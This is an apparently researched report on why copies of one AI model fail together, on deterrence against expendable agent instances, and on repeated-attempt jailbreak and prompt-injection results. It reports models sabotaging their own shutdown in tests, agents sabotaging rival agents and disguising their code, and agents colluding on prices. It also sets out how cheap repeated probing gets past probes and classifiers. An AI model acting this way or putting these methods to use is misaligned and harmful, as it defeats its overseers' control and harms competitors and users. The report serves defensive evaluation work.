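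### What prompts, contexts and models can change

Two instances with the same weights are more like one program run twice than like two students. Random sampling makes their outputs differ slightly, so a vote among several instances removes errors that come from an unlucky sample, but not errors that the model makes almost every time.

*Odds Law* and *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a paper on running models in a mathematics competition, both use a formula for how many independent votes a group is worth. With n voters and an average correlation ρ between their errors,

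effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6 independent votes, and a thousand count as 3.3. The total cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many copies the operator adds. The formula describes how much the vote share varies, so it gives only a rough idea of the error rate. The competition team tried to lower ρ by giving each attempt a different strategy, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, but this did not help. Changing the prompt moved the expected score by about two points, while using a stronger model raised it by eight.

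Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found much the same in programming. They had 12 models solve 224 problems in five languages with three kinds of prompt, including one that asked for unconventional solutions. The prompt had almost no effect on which tests the programs failed, and the language had only a modest effect. Voting among three or five programs gave 43% or 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if failures were independent. When all the programs came from one model, the figure was below 30%. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, which are often the cases a second check is meant to catch.

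Even so, groups built from one model were right more often, 94% of the time against 91% for mixed groups of five. Strong models had more programs that passed the initial screening, so they probably supplied more of the single-model groups. An operator who adds weaker models for diversity can therefore lose more accuracy than the diversity adds.

Giving the reviewer a different context from the writer's helps when the error comes from the writer's context. A reviewer that never opens the web page containing a prompt injection will not read the hostile instructions, and one that sees only the finished program cannot pick up a false assumption from the writer's notes. But if the weights lead both the writer and the reviewer to misread the same requirement, a fresh context will not help. The operator can do better by giving the reviewer other evidence, for example by having it run the program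 or look up the original document.

Using different models helps, but they still make many of the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among models from the same developer and among more accurate models. Retraining one base model with a different random seed also helps only a little. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two judges made this way had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

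Models from different families can still make the same errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) built two-stage fact-checkers from Qwen and Gemma models and found that using a checker from the other family did not reduce the number of shared errors. Replacing the judge helped more when the stages' errors overlapped less, with a gain of 10 percentage points in the arrangement with the least overlap and 3 points in the one with the most, though the study compared only six arrangements. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) chose groups of models by a measure of diversity and found that they gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks. The largest reduction was 4.3 wrong answers per 100 questions, on a very hard test, Humanity's Last Exam, but there the diverse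 groups also left 5.5 more questions per 100 without an answer.

Shared errors do less damage when someone can recognise a right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models the same legal questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, 87% of them on average chose the same wrong answer. Yet on 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. An attacker can often use that one success because the result can be checked. For example, a stolen password either opens the account or doesn't. A defender who asks 15 models whether an action is safe usually has no such test and must trust the majority.

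### Penalties for something that ends anyway

A redundant system can afford to lose a component, and so can a group of agents that is attacking one. This changes how well penalties work. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, treats crime as a choice under uncertainty. People offend if the expected utility is greater than what they could get by spending their time and money otherwise. For an offence that brings in Y, with a probability p of conviction and a punishment equivalent to losing f, the expected utility is

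p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y)

where U gives the value a person places on an amount of money. For someone who is neutral about risk, this is just Y − pf. A theft worth $1,000 with a 5% chance of a $50,000 penalty has an expected value of minus $1,500.

In this model a society can make punishment less certain but more severe. Policing costs money, so if offenders are neutral about risk, the cheapest policy is to catch very few and punish them very heavily. Becker notes that real offenders seem to respond more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of punishment, which in his model implies that they like risk. This trade-off isn't available with an expendable instance, because the instance will end with its task anyway and stopping it early takes away only the rest of that task. If f is close to zero, the expected utility stays close to U(Y) for any p, so even certain detection doesn't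 deter the instance.

Prison also prevents crime by keeping offenders away from victims. Ending an instance has no such effect if another starts a second later, so a defender has to disable something the replacements need, such as the account, the hardware or access to the weights.

The formula suggests two other measures. One is to reduce Y. Cancelling a stolen password or reversing a payment makes the offence worthless to every copy at once, without identifying any of them. The other is to apply f to the person or company that launched the agents, who can still lose money, accounts and liberty. This requires tracing them, so a low p again becomes a serious weakness. A developer can also train the model out of the behaviour, which changes what later instances tend to do but deters an existing instance only if it cares about its successors.

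The theory applies only to the extent that an agent weighs consequences, which present models do unevenly. If an instance's goal is to finish its own task, being stopped would make it fail, so the threat of stopping it might deter it. The threat is less likely to deter an instance that serves a shared goal. In the July 2026 incident, some agents risked their own tasks for the group.

### Why risky probing pays

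Suppose a human attacker directs the agents, and each probe of a company's defences has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing $10,000, for an expected gain of $10. A burglar who runs a 1% risk of a $50,000 penalty on each try faces an expected penalty of $500, so he doesn't try. If an instance can make the same probe for 10 cents, its operator gains $9.90 per probe on average, even if the defender catches and blocks every instance that fails.

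A failed probe can also be useful, because it shows which actions set off an alarm. A careful intruder avoids actions that might expose the whole operation, but an operator with expendable instances can have one of them take such an action and let the rest learn from the result.

This reasoning can apply to ordinary companies as well as criminals. A company that runs a hundred agents on a job might tell them to take shortcuts, then keep the best result and discard the others. The company benefits from the shortcut that worked, while other people bear much of the damage from the ones that failed.

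Probing stops being profitable when the operator loses more than one instance to a single detection. Suppose each failed probe has a 1% chance of leading the defender to close the flaw and ban all of the operator's accounts, which would destroy $5,000 of future profit. Each probe then has an expected loss of $50 and an expected gain of $10. Defenders should therefore look for what the instances have in common, such as a payment card, a server or an unusual method of attack, and act on that instead of blocking them one at a time. Losing a rare attack method is especially damaging to the operator, because making more copies can't restore a flaw that the defender has repaired.

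### Parts built to be killed

Defenders can also benefit from how easy copies are to make. *Crash-Only Software* (Candea and Fox, 2003) proposed building Internet services from parts that stop only by crashing and start only by recovering. Every system crashes sometimes, so it needs good recovery code. In ordinary software this code rarely runs and is little tested, but crash-only software runs it at every start. Crashing can also be quicker. In an informal comparison, a Windows XP machine took 61 seconds to shut down cleanly and restart, and 48 seconds to restart after a crash.

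The off-switch is entirely outside the part it controls and uses none of that part's code. It can be a command to the operating system to end a program, or the power switch of a real or virtual machine. Some models have sabotaged their own shutdown in tests, so an agent may not cooperate with a stop procedure that asks it to save its work and exit. Powering off its virtual machine does not require its cooperation, provided that the agent has no control over the machine's host.

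When a restart costs little, the operator can restart a part that only seems faulty. Candea and Fox point out that leaving a suspect part running may be riskier than restarting a healthy one. If a restart wastes $2 of work and a misbehaving agent would do $10,000 of damage, it is worth restarting any agent with more than a 1-in-5,000 chance of misbehaving. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of 10,000 instances, restarting them costs only $200. Operators can also restart healthy instances on a schedule, before errors build up in a long context.

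The rest of the system has to tolerate these sudden stops. Candea and Fox require that all important lasting data be kept in dedicated stores, that parts borrow resources only for a limited time, and that each request carry everything a replacement needs to continue the work. Under deliberately introduced faults, their prototype completed 78% more requests when small parts were restarted than it did without such restarts.

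Most requests must also be safe to repeat. Reading a file twice does no harm, but a replacement copy that repeats a payment sends the money twice. An agent's operator can give each payment a unique number so the bank rejects a duplicate. An email to a customer has no such protection once sent.

### What a restart leaves behind

Killing an instance removes only what was inside it, so a restart makes the system safe only if nothing harmful survives elsewhere. Candea and Fox say that their design does not handle corrupted data or Byzantine failures, in which a part keeps running but gives wrong or misleading output. They recommend other methods for these problems, including a three-way vote, but a vote is a poor safeguard if the voters are copies of one model.

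Notes are the most obvious place for a fault to survive a restart, since a prompt injection can sit in any summary, plan or message that an agent saves for its replacement. The injection may also spread to unaffected instances. Rausand and Lundteigen separate such cascading failures from common-cause failures, and the remedies differ. A different model may resist a prompt injection that the first one followed, but the surest way to stop the spread is to keep instances from reading each other's notes unchecked. Keeping notes in dedicated stores helps, because the operator then knows where to look and can return to a version from before the fault. Logs should be kept where the agents can't change them, or a restart may destroy the only evidence of what went wrong.

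Credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let a program use other systems, also remain usable after an agent is switched off if it has copied them to another machine. Following Candea and Fox's time limits on borrowed resources, the operator could issue keys that expire within minutes and cancel an instance's keys whenever its machine is switched off. The operator must also find any programs the agent started elsewhere, since these have to be switched off separately.

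Restarting an agent does not fix faults in its weights. Candea and Fox cap the number of retries, and for agents, reaching such a cap would also be a warning. If several replacements in a row have to be stopped for the same reason, they probably share a cause. The operator should then stop the whole fleet until someone has changed the model, the scaffold or the agents' permissions.

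## Experiments with attackers who try again

An operator has good reason to stop after repeated failures, but an attacker can keep trying. Since 2024, researchers have measured how much repeated attempts help attackers, first with jailbreaks and then with prompt injections against agents.

### Ten thousand versions of one request

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) automated a simple attack. Their program took a harmful request, made small random changes that left it readable, and sent it to a model. A second model judged whether the answer was harmful. If it wasn't, the program tried again with new changes, up to 10,000 times. Any customer could run the attack because it doesn't require access to the model's inner workings.

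The researchers used 159 HarmBench requests, which later studies of repeated jailbreaks also used. When they made each request once, unchanged, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to one of them (0.6%). It gave harmful answers to 41% within 100 varied attempts and 78% within 10,000. OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 50% within 100 attempts, at a cost of $9, and 89% within 10,000. Images and spoken requests also worked, though images succeeded less often than text (56% versus 87% on GPT-4o within 7,200 attempts). These models are now old, and their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the experiment still shows that a model can refuse nearly every harmful request when asked once and yet answer most of them after many varied attempts.

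Within 500 attempts on text requests, the random changes made success 3.5 to 22 times as common as resending the same words did. Hughes and colleagues think this is because varied requests produce more varied answers.

When the researchers resent versions that had worked once, they got a harmful answer only about 20% of the time. That still helps an attacker with many instances a great deal. One instance may need thousands of attempts to find a working version, but it can then share that version with the others, which may need only a few attempts each.

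Repeated attempts also give an automatic judge more chances to make mistakes. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, it will flag at least one answer in 63% of 100-attempt runs, even if the model never misbehaves. Hughes and colleagues therefore checked every flagged answer by hand. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows how success rates can be inflated without such checks. Repeating unchanged requests produced an apparent success rate of 100% when the check looked only for refusal phrases. The rate was 50% when a language model assessed the answers, and 42% in an informal human review.

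The program also stopped working on a request after its first apparent success, so it made few attempts at easy requests. Schaeffer and colleagues found that growth-rate estimates from two methods differed more on these data than on mathematics data with a fixed 10,000 attempts per problem. Such details affect the exact shape of the curve but not the broad rise from 0.6% to 78%.

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute found a similar rise with agents. It tried five kinds of hijacking attack 25 times each against an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If all five had been equally likely to work, three attempts would have raised the rate above 90%, so some of them must have failed almost every time.

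### Prompt injection by number of attempts

AI companies publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested it. Anthropic's cards give some of the most detailed figures on repeated prompt injection. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports one set, from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. A single strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, worked 4.7% of the time. The attacker succeeded 33.6% of the time within ten attempts and 63% within 100. Rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did worse, with rates as high as 92%.

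The card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, contained a much sharper contrast between two settings. VentureBeat reported that attacks in a restricted coding environment failed every time across 200 attempts. When the agent operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts the rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's extra safeguards. These last two percentages equal 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later tests of computer use had 14 scenarios, so the whole measured effect of the safeguards probably comes from three scenarios.

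For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used a newer benchmark that Gray Swan built with the British and American government AI institutes and several developers. It had 1,130 attacks from a public competition and 28 scenarios in which a successful attack would cause serious harm, such as leaking private data or moving money. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time with 15. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of an OpenAI model, they succeeded 3.1% of the time with one attempt and 20.0% with 15, so one attempt against Sol was more likely to work than 15 against Opus 5. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards, while the other companies' public services may have included some.

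In the next card, for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported 0.1% for one attempt and 1.0% for 15 on an enlarged version of the benchmark, where Opus 5 got 0.4% and 4.8%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, describes that model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it covers. But Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from its own users less often than the other models in Anthropic's agent tests, so better resistance to injected instructions doesn't imply better resistance to misuse.

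The newest pair, from November 2026, are Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. They are one model under two names, and Mythos has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). An attack rate for either name can therefore depend on the software around the model as well as its weights.

### Why the curves rise more slowly than the formula

If every target were equally vulnerable, the formula for independent attempts would predict 38% for Opus 4.5 within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The first prediction is only a little too high, but the second is far above the measured 63%. The same pattern appears in other tests:

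| Test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Predicted if equally vulnerable | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | about 3% | 2.0% |
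| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 33% (13 of 40 scenarios) |
| Opus 5, graphical interface | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% (1 of 14 scenarios) |

The last row shows most clearly that an average can hide large differences between scenarios. About 15 of the 2,800 attempts on Opus 5 through the graphical interface succeeded, an average of 0.54%, but all the successes were in one scenario. Each attempt there had a 7.5% chance of success, while in each of the other 13 scenarios, all 200 attempts failed.

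A similar split would explain the figures for Opus 4.5. Suppose that attacks never work on 37% of the targets and work 7.5% of the time on each of the rest. Single attempts would then succeed 4.7% of the time, and the attacker would break 34% of targets within ten attempts and 63% within 100, almost exactly as measured. The Beta model, which spreads success rates smoothly instead of dividing targets into two groups, fits less well. It gives 28% for ten attempts when fitted to the figures for 1 and 100.

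The jailbreak data in *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) support the idea of a split. In up to 100 attempts on each request, some requests worked nearly every time, while many never worked. A single Beta distribution couldn't represent this, so the paper's model adds a group of requests with no chance of success.

Three percentages can't establish that any target is immune, though, because a target where one attempt in 10,000 succeeds would look immune after 100. The two explanations also forecast different results for 1,000 attempts on Opus 4.5. The version with an immune group still predicts 63%, while the Beta version predicts about 84%.

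If failures are concentrated in a few situations, an attacker who finds one of them can expect a much higher success rate than the published average. Anthropic illustrates the danger of prompt injection with one email that reaches a thousand inboxes, where agents summarise it for their users. An attacker would test different emails first and send the best one, so there could be more victims than the one expected from a 0.1% success rate averaged over many attacks and scenarios.

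### Lowering the curve or flattening it

Defences can reduce the chance of success by a similar factor for all attempts, or they can make additional attempts less productive. The difference is easiest to see in the curve that Hughes and colleagues fitted to their jailbreak results:

−log(ASR@N) = a · N^(−b)

ASR@N is the share of targets broken within N attempts. A larger a lowers the whole curve, and a smaller b flattens it. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, success rates of 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000 imply that b is about 0.28. A defence that doubled a would cut success at 10,000 attempts from 78% to 61%. A defence that halved b but left success at 100 attempts unchanged would cut success at 10,000 to 62%. The attacker would then need about 120,000 attempts to get back to 78% if a had doubled, but about a million if b had halved.

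In the jailbreak experiments, b was similar for many models while a varied widely, so differences in safety training seem mostly to have changed the curve's height. The attacker had more influence on its slope, since randomly changing the requests made success rise more steeply than plain repetition did. Biroli found that the exponent drifts as attempts accumulate, which makes any single value of b doubtful over a long range, but this gives no reason to think that defences flatten the curve more than Hughes and colleagues found. In their tests, the fit on the first 1,000 attempts also underestimated success at 10,000 for the models that attackers broke most often.

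A result at a single number of attempts can't show whether a defense lowers the attacker's success rate from the start, slows its rise over repeated attempts, or both. For example, Hughes and colleagues tested a model protected by circuit breakers, a training method that disrupts the model's internal processing as it starts to produce something harmful. They broke it on 52% of requests within 10,000 attempts, compared with 94% for a related model without that protection.

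The same problem affects Anthropic's tests of prompt injection probes, which inspect what an agent's tools return and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction. Gray Swan ran an automated attacker called Shade 200 times on each of 40 coding scenarios. According to the Fable 5.1 card, the probes cut the share of attempts on Opus 5 that succeeded from 2.68% to 0.39%, and the number of scenarios with at least one success from 27 to 11. The probes made each attempt about seven times less likely to succeed, so 200 attempts with probes may amount to roughly 29 without them. Perhaps 29 attempts without probes would also have broken only 11 scenarios, in which case more attempts might break the other 16 despite the probes.

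Tests with a stronger version of Shade suggest that delay is a large part of the benefit. Gray Swan trained that version for longer and on more varied attacks. Results for models with extended thinking, meaning that they write out their reasoning before they act, were:

| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios broken, no probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
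|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 86.87% | 34.09% | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 19.47% | 15.76% | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

On Opus 5, the probes stopped four out of five attacks that would otherwise have worked, but they didn't protect any scenario from an attacker with 200 attempts. The probes would still be valuable if a blocked attempt led someone to ban the attacker or fix the weakness, but if the attacker can just try again, a block only delays them a little.

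There is some evidence that one defence does more than delay attackers. Auto mode, Anthropic's strongest safeguard for browser agents, combines the probes with a classifier, a small model that blocks dangerous actions before the agent takes them, so an attack has to get past both. Attackers had ten attempts at each of 110 browser scenarios. They broke 10 scenarios against Fable 5.1 alone and none when auto mode was on. But ten attempts are too few to show whether attackers would keep failing if they had more. By the rule of three, no failures in 110 scenarios is also compatible with attackers being able to break up to about 2.7% of similar scenarios within ten attempts.

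### What a fixed list of attacks misses

Benchmarks usually replay previously collected attacks. This makes results easy to repeat, but a real attacker would change their attacks in response to the model's defences. Trying more attacks from a fixed list only tests the model against an attacker who persists but doesn't learn.

A fixed list of attacks also favours models released after it was written. The attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark came from competitions in which participants attacked particular models, and Anthropic warns that those models tend to score worse because the attacks are tailored to them. It marked Gemini 3.1 Pro's result as not directly comparable for this reason, and in the later card it left out models that had been competition targets. A new model does well on old attacks partly because nobody has yet had a chance to design attacks against it.

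Lists of attacks also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic retired an earlier Gray Swan benchmark because Claude models had been close to the best possible score for several releases. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had also saturated the usual robustness tests. OpenAI trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, through self-play, a method in which models improve by competing with each other.

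A fixed benchmark missed a weakness in Fable 5.1 that a stronger attacker found. When one of Fable 5.1's classifiers suspects that a request involves cyberattacks, the system passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. On the fixed benchmark, this made no visible difference, as attacks worked in 1 of the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 answered (about 0.06%) and 4 of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 answered itself (about 0.07%). Against the stronger Shade attacker, every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, which handled about 64% of the requests. The results imply that roughly nine out of ten attacks on Opus 4.8 worked. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, although the classifier may have sent the most dangerous requests to Opus 4.8.

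Shade isn't a fully adaptive attacker either. Gray Swan trains it against earlier Claude models and then runs it unchanged against the new one. An attacker who could keep training against the new model might do better. But Shade trains on the same scenarios used in the test. Anthropic considers this much more generous to the attacker than real conditions, because real attackers usually don't know how a company has set up its agent, and repeated attempts increase their risk of detection.

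That objection is strong for an agent with private instructions inside one company, but weaker for a product that anybody can buy. An attacker can cheaply run copies of the same browser agent at home, give them the same kind of email or web page, and make thousands of attempts without touching a victim's system. The attacker may still have to guess what a particular victim has changed, but can save the real attempts for attacks that worked at home.

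### One model with several scores

The published results for Opus 5 vary so much that a ranking across different cards would be meaningless. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time on the first version of the newer benchmark and 4.8% on the second. The second version had 37 scenarios instead of 28 and 1,804 attacks instead of 1,130. For the later test, Anthropic also turned on the classifiers that pass some requests to older models.

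In coding tests with extended thinking, the original Shade attacker succeeded on 0.56% of attempts in the Opus 5 card and 2.68% in the Fable 5.1 card. The fallback to Opus 4.8 probably accounts for most of this increase, since the older model answered 57% of the requests in the later test. The attacker's success rate against Sonnet 5, which had no fallback in that test, was 0.31% in one card and 0.3% in the other. When Gray Swan used the stronger attacker instead, the success rate against Opus 5 rose to 90.93%. Gray Swan also found that runs labelled "without thinking" for the Claude 5 models had in fact used thinking, so some earlier comparisons between the two settings were wrong.

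Even within one table, the ranking can depend on whether one counts successful attempts or broken scenarios. In the graphical interface tests in the Opus 5 card, 7.14% of attempts on Opus 4.8 succeeded when it used extended thinking and 6.21% when it didn't. But attackers broke 7 of the 14 scenarios with thinking and 9 without. Adding probes to the version with thinking reduced successful attempts to 5.11%, but the number of broken scenarios rose to 8. With only 14 scenarios, one lucky attempt can account for that increase. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* also reports that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks.

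Figures for different numbers of attempts are even harder to compare. GPT-5.6 Sol's 20.0% within 15 attempts doesn't show that it is safer than Opus 4.5, which had 33.6% within ten, because the attacks and scenarios were different and correcting for the extra five attempts would require knowing how vulnerability varies between the targets. Likewise, Opus 4.6's 0% after 200 attempts in coding doesn't show that it is safer than Opus 5, which faced a different attacker.

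The most useful figure depends on how an attacker would use the attempts. A company worried about one malicious web page that thousands of agents will read needs to know how often the best attack works on a single reading. If it is protecting one valuable system from an intruder who will keep trying, it needs to know the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeds within the number of attempts the intruder can make before someone intervenes.

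## Experiments with groups of copies

Repeated attacks mostly don't affect one another, because each attempt meets the same target in the same state. But instances working at the same time can interfere with or help each other, because they share code, queues, markets and messages. In August 2026, Anthropic published experiments with groups of up to 80 Claude agents, which show how a group can fail even when each member behaves sensibly. Other researchers have measured how often models make the same mistakes and when voting removes those mistakes.

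### When every instance makes the same choice

Eighteen of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name, a nuisance that a programmer could fix in minutes. Acting alike did much more damage when Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote small background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

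Each agent had a good reason for its choice. If slots open unpredictably, the program that sends the most requests is most likely to get the next one, and one such program adds little load to the system. But agents with the same weights and similar instructions tend to arrive at the same solution, so all the programs start sending frequent requests at once. As the queue gets more crowded, each agent has even more reason to keep sending them. A test of one agent on an idle system would probably have found nothing wrong. The figure comes from a single run, so it is evidence of how badly such a system can fail but not of how often.

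A shared bad choice does this kind of damage only if the instances also depend on something they share. In several runs of a writing workshop, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", which did no harm. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to build something impressive, more than half built either a compiler or a ray tracer, a program that draws scenes by simulating light. They ran into similar failures, although they could have warned each other. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it, the agents settled on the same strategy and all betrayed at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward.

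Anthropic suggests giving agents a central forum where they can agree on rules, but adds that this depends on their instructions and on how willing the model is to cooperate. An operator can also add randomness by having the scaffold make each agent wait a random time before retrying an action that conflicted with another agent's. Computer networks have long done this with devices whose messages collide. It works even if every instance would have chosen the same delay on its own.

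### Prices, turf wars and hidden facts

Similar behaviour can also remove competition that other people rely on. Anthropic had three to eight agents play sellers with identical wholesale costs in a pricing game, and told each to maximise its own profit. In the textbook version of this game, sellers undercut one another until the price falls to cost. Agents with a private channel began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still colluded by matching each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board.

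An inspector searching for secret messages would have found none in the second version. Sellers with nothing in common can also learn to follow each other's prices, so the experiment doesn't prove that copying caused the collusion. Copies may collude more easily, though, because each can predict fairly well how the others will react to a price cut from how it would react itself.

Instances of the same model can still work against each other. In another experiment, Anthropic told three instances of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and did not tell them about each other. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began sabotaging them. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed competing programs, and disguised their code as another agent's. Anthropic ran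 120 of these contests per model. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, while most of those with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Whether copies act as one group therefore depends on their instructions and the model's social skills, as well as on their shared weights.

Groups can also make poor use of what their members know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four agents favoured the wrong option, while the facts that decisively favoured the right one were each known to only one agent. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Over 400 trials per model, groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running on the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. A single agent with all the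 facts was right almost every time, so the groups' errors came from the discussion rather than from any difficulty in the reasoning.

If a company uses several instances as monitors, and one has read the file that reveals an intrusion while three others have read only ordinary logs, a majority vote can overrule the warning. But believing every lone dissenter is also unsafe. Anthropic tested agents that had to choose routes using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. As that rate increased, the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. A better rule is to let one warning trigger a check of the evidence behind it, which takes little work if the warning is false.

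### Searching together and searching apart

Coordination looks most useful in Anthropic's search for software flaws. The 45 agents that worked together found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about ten flaws per million tokens. The agents that worked separately found 21 using 6.5 million, or about three per million. The agents in the group reviewed one another's findings, and another agent decided which were new and valid, so the totals depend on that agent's accuracy.

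Anthropic had told the separate agents to search only the core directories of each project, and within those directories most of this advantage disappears. About half of the group's findings came from elsewhere, so the group seems to have gained mainly from being able to search where flaws were easiest to find. Its agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which Anthropic expects to matter more in future. The model made a larger difference, since a coordinating group running on Opus 4.8 instead of Mythos Preview found only 41 flaws.

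The group found 12 of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found, or about 57%. Biologists use this kind of overlap to estimate how many fish live in a lake. If the group found about 133 flaws in the core directories, and that was also about 57% of the flaws there, the total would be about 230, and both searches would have missed around 90 of them. The true total is probably higher, because two searches by the same model tend to find the same easy flaws.

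Searching for flaws suits copies because an agent that misses one doesn't spoil another agent's work, whereas agents building software together can get in each other's way. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours creating an online fantasy game, and tracked what share of their proposed changes entered the shared code. This share fell as the groups grew, steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but they completed few of them because many conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of theirs, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still completed their changes. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

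### How often different models make the same mistake

An operator can use different models to avoid identical mistakes, but their errors often overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. In a second comparison, of 349 models on questions with more options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

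The same paper simulated 20 firms advertising the same job, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a randomly chosen model. About 20% of applicants were rejected by all 20 firms, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit, so not every shared rejection was a mistake, but the 20 decisions still protected applicants far less than unrelated rankings would have.

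Comparing errors fairly requires a correction for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% by chance alone. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that removes this effect:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

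Observed agreement is the chance that the two models give the same answer, calculated from the probability each assigns to every option. Expected agreement is the level that unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. A score of zero means that the two models agree no more than such unrelated models would.

Goel and colleagues applied this measure to 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. They also had nine models judge written answers from other models. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51%, compared with 41%). Having a different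 model judge the work therefore doesn't remove the bias if the two models are similar.

The models in both papers are old, but the problem persists. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, from May 2026, reports an average correlation of 0.39 between judges' errors. The judges also share a bias that no vote among them can correct. In about half of the errors that all nine shared, they chose the label "contradiction", which was correct for only 16.5% of items.

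Reducing the correlation also helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

chance that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ · √[p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)]

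Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. Cutting the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one model with another that accepts 10% of false claims lowers that share to 6.3%. An operator may therefore gain more from a better checker than from one whose errors are less correlated.

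Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read 15 open models' judgments from their internal activity. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families (0.26 on average) than in pairs from the same family (0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another type of classifier, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so an operator would do better to test particular pairs than to choose them by family.

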